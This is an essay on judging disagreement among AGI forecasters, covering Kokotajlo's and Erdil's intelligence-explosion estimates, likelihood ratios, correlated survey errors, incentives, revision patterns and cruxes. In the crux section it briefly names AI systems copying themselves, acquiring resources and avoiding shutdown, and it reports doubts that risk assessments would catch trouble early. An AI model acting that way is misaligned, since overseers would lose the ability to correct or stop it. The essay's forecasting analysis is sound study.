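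Alexander notes that the Metaculus forecast for an easier version of AGI began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose again, then dropped sharply in the spring of 2022. If the later date was right, the crowd had been about 25 years off three years earlier. He still prefers these forecasts to a guess, because people who dismiss them tend to assume the error lies in the direction they already favored.

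Forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks. One of the tournament's unresolved questions is more directly about human-level AI. It is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Hadshar and the institute report a median forecast of 1% among superforecasters and 9% among AI specialists, only five of whom answered. If Bostrom says yes, the two medians will have squared errors of 0.98 and 0.83, and both groups will have been badly wrong. If he doesn't, the errors will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the result will barely distinguish a forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 from one who expects it in 2200.

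## How to weigh a disagreement between forecasters

Forecasters' records don't yet show whose long-range dates to trust, so readers have to compare the reasons behind conflicting forecasts. A conversation that Patel published on November 27, 2026 is a good example. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put it at about 20%. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and so improve their successors faster and faster. Patel had planned a debate, but the two agreed on more than he expected, including that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that a serious plan was needed in either case.

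### Checking that both mean the same event

The probabilities in Patel's written summary don't quite match what the two men said at the start of the conversation.

| Source of the wording | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's summary | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Kokotajlo over 50%, Erdil around 20% |
| Erdil | A software-only singularity, on a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data | Within three years | Erdil 10 to 20%, Kokotajlo over 50% |
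| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | During 2027 | Slightly better than even |

Erdil's three years end in November 2029, almost 11 months after the deadline in the summary. If the probability were spread evenly over that time, his 10 to 20% would become about 7 to 14% before 2029. The 20% in the summary may be a rounded figure. It may also include ways of using more chips to get AI better than any expert, which his own definition excludes.

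Part of the gap between two forecasts can also come from a condition that only one of them assumes. The AI Futures Project's published dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 55% under that assumption, and he thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out an explosion before 2029. His overall probability would then be 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%. If Erdil's 20% already allowed for a slowdown, the assumption would account for almost a third of the 35-point gap between them.

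A third forecast from the same month shows how misleading a probability can be without its time frame. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. His forecast covers only one year and assumes no slowdown. If the yearly chance stayed the same, the cumulative chance would reach about 57% by the end of 2028. So although the one in three figure seems to put him between Erdil and Kokotajlo, he is at least as close to Kokotajlo.

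The same group's forecasts can seem contradictory when the question changes. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 was only 13%. The later question required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. More superforecasters answered the later question, but its harder target probably explains most of the difference.

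### Odds and likelihood ratios

If Kokotajlo and Erdil do mean the same event, their probabilities are easier to compare as odds, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Erdil's 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The bottom of Kokotajlo's range, 50%, becomes 1 to 1, which is four times as high.

Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. If *H* is the hypothesis that an explosion will come before 2029 and *E* is a piece of evidence, then

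new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis. Evidence with a ratio of 4 would take Erdil from 20% to 50%. If he started from 10%, the low end of his range, he would need a ratio of 9 to reach 50%.

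That evidence would close the gap only if Kokotajlo had already accounted for it. If it were new to both and they agreed about its strength, Kokotajlo would go from 50% to 80% when Erdil went from 20% to 50%, and their odds would still differ by a factor of four. Both follow the field closely, so they probably disagree less about the facts than about what the facts imply, or about how likely an explosion seemed before they looked at recent evidence.

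Two pieces of evidence that each double the odds will together quadruple them only if learning one leaves the other just as informative. METR's report on Anthropic and a forecast that someone revised because of it should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

### Three pieces of evidence

The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how the method works. The last column starts from Erdil's 20%.

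| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if an explosion comes before 2029 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has explained how brains store memories, and builders don't need to know | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Nobody has explained it, and builders do need to know | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 8% |
| By the end of 2027, a deployed system learns lastingly on the job | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
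| The head of an AI company names a near date | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |

The strength of the evidence about memory depends on whether builders need the explanation, which is the third premise of the brain-understanding argument. If they do, an explosion before 2029 would require neuroscientists to have the answer already or find it very soon. If they don't, neuroscientists would probably still be puzzled in 2026 whether or not an explosion was coming, so their puzzlement isn't evidence about the date.

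Someone who is unsure can combine the two cases. If *q* is the probability that builders need the explanation, these numbers give a likelihood ratio of 1 − 2q/3. When *q* is 10%, the ratio is 0.93, which lowers a probability of 20% to 19%. When *q* is 30%, the ratio is 0.8, which lowers it to 17%. People do disagree about *q*. Hadshar and the institute quote a team in the 2022 tournament, some of whose members thought AI would require a better understanding of human mental processes. They and their teammates could agree on every fact about neuroscience and still draw different conclusions from those facts.

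Kokotajlo and Erdil have both known for years that nobody has explained memory. Their probabilities should already reflect this, so neither should adjust his forecast for it now.

A system that learned on the job would be much better evidence, because it would have an ability that current systems lack and that much of AI research may require. If no such system appeared by the end of 2027, the ratio would be 0.4/0.8, or one half, and Erdil's 20% would fall to 11%.

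But Kokotajlo expects weaknesses like the inability to learn lastingly to disappear *after* AI automates research. If he is right, an intelligence explosion could begin before any deployed system has overcome this weakness, so the presence or absence of lasting learning would be weaker evidence. A company might also announce "continual learning" when it had only improved its system's note-taking, so an announcement deserves a lower likelihood ratio than six months of measured improvement in a real job.

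A near date from a company head is weak evidence because company heads often name near dates, and some of those dates have already passed. A move to a much later date would be stronger evidence. If the head of a leading company moved a forecast from 2028 to 2040, and such a reversal were four times as likely without an explosion before 2029 as with one, Erdil's 20% probability of an explosion by then should fall to about 6%.

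### When expert judgment deserves trust

Assigning these ratios takes judgment, and many readers would prefer to leave that to experts. The psychologist James Shanteau studied when leaving it to experts is sensible. His *Competence in Experts* (1992) compared fields in which experts tend to judge well, such as weather forecasting, livestock judging and chess, with fields in which they tend to judge badly, such as stock picking and parole decisions. The experts who judged well mostly dealt with things rather than human behavior, faced similar problems repeatedly, and found out whether they had been right.

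Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion from opposite starting points. Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment contains regular cues and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. They warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel equally sure when neither condition holds. They also noted that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others.

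AI researchers get quick feedback only on their short-term forecasts. An engineer who launches training runs every week soon learns whether her guesses about them were right, so her opinion of next month's model is worth a lot. She has had no such feedback on an intelligence explosion, because she has never seen one, or ten years in which one failed to arrive. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know the field but lack forecasting skill, that superforecasters have the reverse problem, and that no evidence shows how to weight the two groups. The lack of feedback affects Kokotajlo and Erdil equally. Their intuitions about an explosion deserve little trust, but a reader can still examine their arguments and their shorter-term forecasts.

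*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between two experts.

| Evidence | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| How well each answers the other | Expects automated research to overcome missing abilities | Doubts that the feedback loop would run for long on a fixed supply of chips |
| Whether other experts agree | Christiano and the other AI Futures forecasters are close to his view | Most surveyed researchers expect human-level AI well after 2029 |
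| Credentials | Worked at OpenAI, now leads a forecasting group | Worked at Epoch AI, now at Google DeepMind |
| Interests | Well known for short timelines | Works for a company that sells AI |
| Track record | *AI 2027* expected too much progress in 2025 | Says some of his forecasts about math and AI company revenue were too conservative |

None of the five clearly favors either man. (Erdil made his admission in a discussion with a former colleague, which Epoch AI published.) The two men's past errors go in opposite directions, which suggests that the truth is somewhere between their forecasts, but there are too few errors to tell where.

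Goldman thought track records were especially useful because a layperson can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. The debate produced predictions of this sort for 2027, including Erdil's about video games and laundry-folding robots and Kokotajlo's about fully automated AI research. By the start of 2028, people will be able to check these predictions even if they can't follow the argument about feedback loops.

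### How 2,778 opinions can count as ten

Goldman warned that agreement among many experts means little if they all got their opinions from the same place. Statisticians can put a number on this. Suppose *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The average of their answers is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

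fully independent answers. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. With a correlation of just 0.1, the formula gives 2,778/278.7, or about ten.

| Correlation between errors | 100 respondents count as | 2,778 respondents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging forecasts cancels the mistakes that people make separately, but not the ones they share. If each person's date is typically off by 20 years, the average of 2,778 independent dates would be off by about five months. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the average would be off by more than six years, and adding another million people would hardly help.

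Nobody knows the true correlation, and 0.1 is only an example. Wide disagreement within a survey doesn't show that the correlation is low. People can give dates decades apart and all be too late because they all failed to foresee the same breakthrough.

Researchers are likely to share errors because they read the same papers, use the same models, answer questions with the same wording and copy each other. According to Hadshar and the institute, one team in the 2022 tournament thought the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community were among the stronger arguments for earlier dates. The team also cited an AI Impacts survey. Anyone who later averaged the tournament with Cotra, Metaculus and AI Impacts would have counted some opinions twice.

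General temperament may also link people's errors. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines forecasts of a catastrophe that seemed unrelated to AI. The third of forecasters most worried about AI gave this catastrophe a 0.14% chance by 2100, while the least worried third gave it 0.01%. A tendency to expect disaster explains this gap more naturally than separate evidence about each danger does.

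Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and computing models all moved toward earlier dates. They describe these methods as independent, but they also acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The agreement therefore deserves less weight than it would if the methods were fully independent.

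### Incentives on both sides

Company heads profit when investors expect powerful AI soon, so they are likely to predict it whether or not it is true. This moves the likelihood ratio toward 1, which makes their forecasts weaker evidence but doesn't make them false.

The same test applies to critics. Someone who has argued for 20 years that deep learning will fail has books, talks and a reputation that depend on that claim. Suppose such a person would call the latest model overhyped 97% of the time if no explosion were coming before 2029, and 90% of the time if one were. The likelihood ratio is 0.93, so the remark is even weaker evidence than the company head's prediction of a near date. In both cases a reader learns much more from the reasons than from the conclusion.

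Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* (2026) reports that many investors began selling shares after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed a slower pace of AI development, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Their support for a slowdown is hard to explain as a simple attempt to attract money. They could still have other motives, such as shaping future regulation or looking responsible, and even if they are sincere, they could be wrong about when machines will think like humans.

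Kokotajlo risked losing valuable shares in OpenAI so that he could speak freely about the company. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, that much of what company leaders say might be marketing hype, but that many of their researchers believe it. Taking that risk is good evidence that he believes it too. He could still be wrong, and he now has a different stake, because much of his public reputation comes from *AI 2027*.

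Erdil's interests are also mixed. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate all work, yet in an interview with Patel they discussed AGI as three decades away. A founder trying to impress investors would have had reason to give an earlier date. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, whose head gives much earlier dates than he does. Neither man's forecast is simply the one that best serves his interests, so their incentives give little reason to trust one over the other.

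### Revisions that all go one way

A sound forecaster often changes her mind, but her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If she expects next month's news to raise her probability from 20% to 30%, she already has a reason to say 30%.

Suppose Kokotajlo puts the probability of an explosion before 2029 at 55%, and gives full automation of AI research during 2027 an 80% chance if that explosion is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. These invented numbers imply a 53% chance of automation in 2027, which fits his "slightly more likely than not". If automation happens that year, the likelihood ratio is four and his probability of an explosion should rise to 83%. If it doesn't, the ratio is one quarter and his probability should fall to 23%, close to Erdil's current probability. Weighted by their chances, the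 two updated probabilities average 0.53 × 83% + 0.47 × 23%, or 55%, which is where he started.

As a deadline approaches and nothing happens, a forecaster should usually lower the probability a little each month, because less time is left. The chance of one large rise balances these many small falls. A long series of small downward revisions to the probability of "before 2029" would therefore be normal.

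A long series of moves toward earlier dates is more suspicious. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, six in a row would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Such a run suggests that the forecaster gives new evidence too little weight, perhaps because she stays too close to her last published date. If so, she should move further than feels comfortable next time. But she may instead have been surprised repeatedly in the same way, which can happen to a careful person. The HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys has also kept moving earlier, but there have been too few surveys to show much, and the researchers didn't question the same people each time.

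Kokotajlo moved his dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Erdil has moved his earlier. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he expected AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker does in about 2045, and by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. If full automation includes physical work, he now expects the harder achievement five years sooner than he had expected the easier one. He has also said that some earlier forecasts were too conservative. Together, these are a modest reason to expect him to move his dates earlier again, and so a reason for him to move them partway now.

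Demis Hassabis has said he was "updating nearer and nearer". Having moved his forecast earlier is fine, but if he expected to keep moving it earlier, his current date was too late by his own standards.

A sudden change can also be sound. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Three months of arguments and new results led him to expect it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He was known for stressing what models can't learn, so he risked some of his reputation by changing his mind. But his new forecast relies partly on METR's findings at Anthropic, so a reader who has already counted those findings shouldn't give his change of mind full weight.

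Repeatedly raising and lowering a forecast can also be a fault. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) that the squared changes in a sound forecaster's probability, p, should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. Someone who goes from 20% to 50% and back has squared changes of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, but is as uncertain as before. One such swing may be bad luck, but several would suggest that the forecaster overreacts to news.

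### Finding the crux

A crux is a question that would change someone's forecast if they changed their answer to it. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes instructions for finding cruxes that were written for a language model, but people can use them just as well. The model must list four to eight smaller questions on which the main question depends, then identify the ones on which reasonable forecasters would disagree. It must state each as a neutral question of fact with two directly contradictory answers, and focus on those that would change the probability most.

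Arithmetic can show which disagreements account for most of the gap between two forecasts. Suppose an explosion can happen before 2029 only if AI automates AI research in time and that automation then sets off a rapid feedback loop. Kokotajlo might give each step a 75% chance, for a total of 56%. Erdil might give automation 60% and the feedback loop 33%, for a total of 20%. Adopting Kokotajlo's estimate for automation would raise Erdil's total only to 25%, while adopting his estimate for the feedback loop would raise it to 45%. These numbers are invented, but they fit Erdil's own account, in which belief in a software-only singularity is the main difference between them.

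The Forecasting Research Institute's four-month tournament in 2022 tested whether discussion brings forecasters who disagree closer together. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Experts and superforecasters still stayed far apart, and Hadshar and the institute report that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other topic. One question asked when a system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060.

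One team of forecasters wrote that its members disagreed because they used different methods. Some projected very recent trends forward, while others took a longer view that included 75 years of optimistic predictions. More facts about the latest model wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about how much recent trends should count.

In 2023 the institute ran a smaller and more intensive study, which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12%. Over about two months, the participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their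 minds.

Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether an organization such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups mostly agreed about timelines, with both giving roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and about how much weight to give long-run experience compared with arguments that AI is unlike anything before it.

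*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by using software to analyze what proponents and critics of AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that they differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, not in their moral values. This is mildly encouraging, since events can test a forecast. But the institute's results suggest that two forecasters can identify exactly where they disagree and still wait years for evidence that changes either one's mind.

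### RAND's three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues propose three cruxes for the wider dispute about AGI, with evidence that might settle each.

| Crux | The disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether current methods will reach AGI with more computing power, more data and gradual improvements | How well models from training runs costing $10 billion or more handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks |
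| Diffusion | How quickly AGI would change the economy and society | Possibly nothing until much stronger systems meet real obstacles to adoption |
| Takeoff | How quickly AI would improve after matching people at key mental tasks | How much AI contributes to AI research, ideally from companies' internal records |

Higher benchmark scores wouldn't settle the disagreement about capability, because they are about equally likely on either view. Success on problems unlike the training data would be more informative, but nobody has a reliable way to tell real generalization from the use of similar examples. The most pessimistic version of the skeptical view holds that current systems also can't invent the methods that would replace them. If that is right, a forecast of early AGI can't rely on automated research.

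Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about takeoff. Growth in the share of AI research that AI does, the obvious measure, doesn't prove that progress is speeding up, because companies might need more and more automation just to maintain the old pace as new ideas become harder to find. Workers' impressions of how much AI speeds them up can also be wrong. In a METR trial described in the RAND report, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

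The best evidence is therefore a measured change in the rate of progress, checked by someone outside the company. METR's study of Anthropic comes close to what RAND asked for. It found faster progress, which favors Kokotajlo, but Erdil would also expect a speedup of about two if shortages of chips and data were going to halt the process later. A speedup that kept growing while the supply of chips stayed fixed would distinguish between their views much better.

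Such evidence might not arrive in time. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano doubts that current methods of assessing risk would detect trouble early enough. RAND's report recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a change of plan. Proposed triggers include an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and the automation of more than half of AI research.

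Language models wrote most of the first draft of that report, according to its introductory pages. RAND's researchers used GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, then checked and revised the text. The cruxes are useful whoever drafted them, because readers can examine the reasoning. But the report contains at least two mistakes. It says that the AI Impacts question about full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. It also repeats a finding, based on a misread spreadsheet column, that expert forecasts look just like non-expert ones. People make such mistakes too, and the report doesn't show whether the models or the researchers made these. The models had also learned from much of the same public writing that forecasters read, so their summary shouldn't count as another independent opinion.

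### Moving toward an equal

Suppose Kokotajlo and Erdil have shared all their evidence, found no misunderstanding, and consider each other equally capable. Philosophers disagree about what they should do next.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen argues for moving toward the other person's view. He imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Neither can reasonably stay confident, since an outsider would have no reason to favor one answer. Applied to the debate, this suggests meeting in the middle. The average of 20% and 50% is 35%, while the midpoint in odds, which changes each side's odds by a factor of two, is 33%.

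Thomas Kelly replies that Christensen's rule ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports 20% and Erdil weighed it correctly, while Kokotajlo made a mistake. The rule still requires both to end up near 35%, even though only Erdil reasoned well. Kelly thinks the disagreement should count for something, but the person who reasoned well may move less. But both men think they reasoned well, so neither can use Kelly's advice to work out whether he is the one who should move less.

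Christensen's view also requires a fair way to decide who counts as an equal. Erdil can't dismiss Kokotajlo for expecting an explosion, since that is the point in dispute. He can cite the slower progress of 2025, and Kokotajlo can cite Erdil's conservative forecasts about math. Adam Elga also defends giving equals equal weight, but he observes in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that people in complicated disputes often disagree about so many related questions that they don't regard each other as equals. This may partly explain why the worried and skeptical participants in the institute's study hardly changed their minds.

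Averaging two forecasts can also be wrong when the forecasters know different things. Suppose both begin at 10%, and each then sees independent evidence that raises the probability to 20%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so together they raise the probability to 36%, but forecasters who compared only their conclusions would agree on 20% and stop. Erdil may have seen unreleased work at Google, and Kokotajlo may have heard things from researchers elsewhere that he can't repeat. They would need to share as much of that evidence as they can before averaging their forecasts.

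An outsider has a simpler task because she has no calculation of her own to defend. If she has checked the deadlines and conditions and finds that neither the arguments nor the track records favor either forecaster, she can reasonably start at about one in three. Before 2027 begins, she should write down what she would have to see that year to change her estimate.
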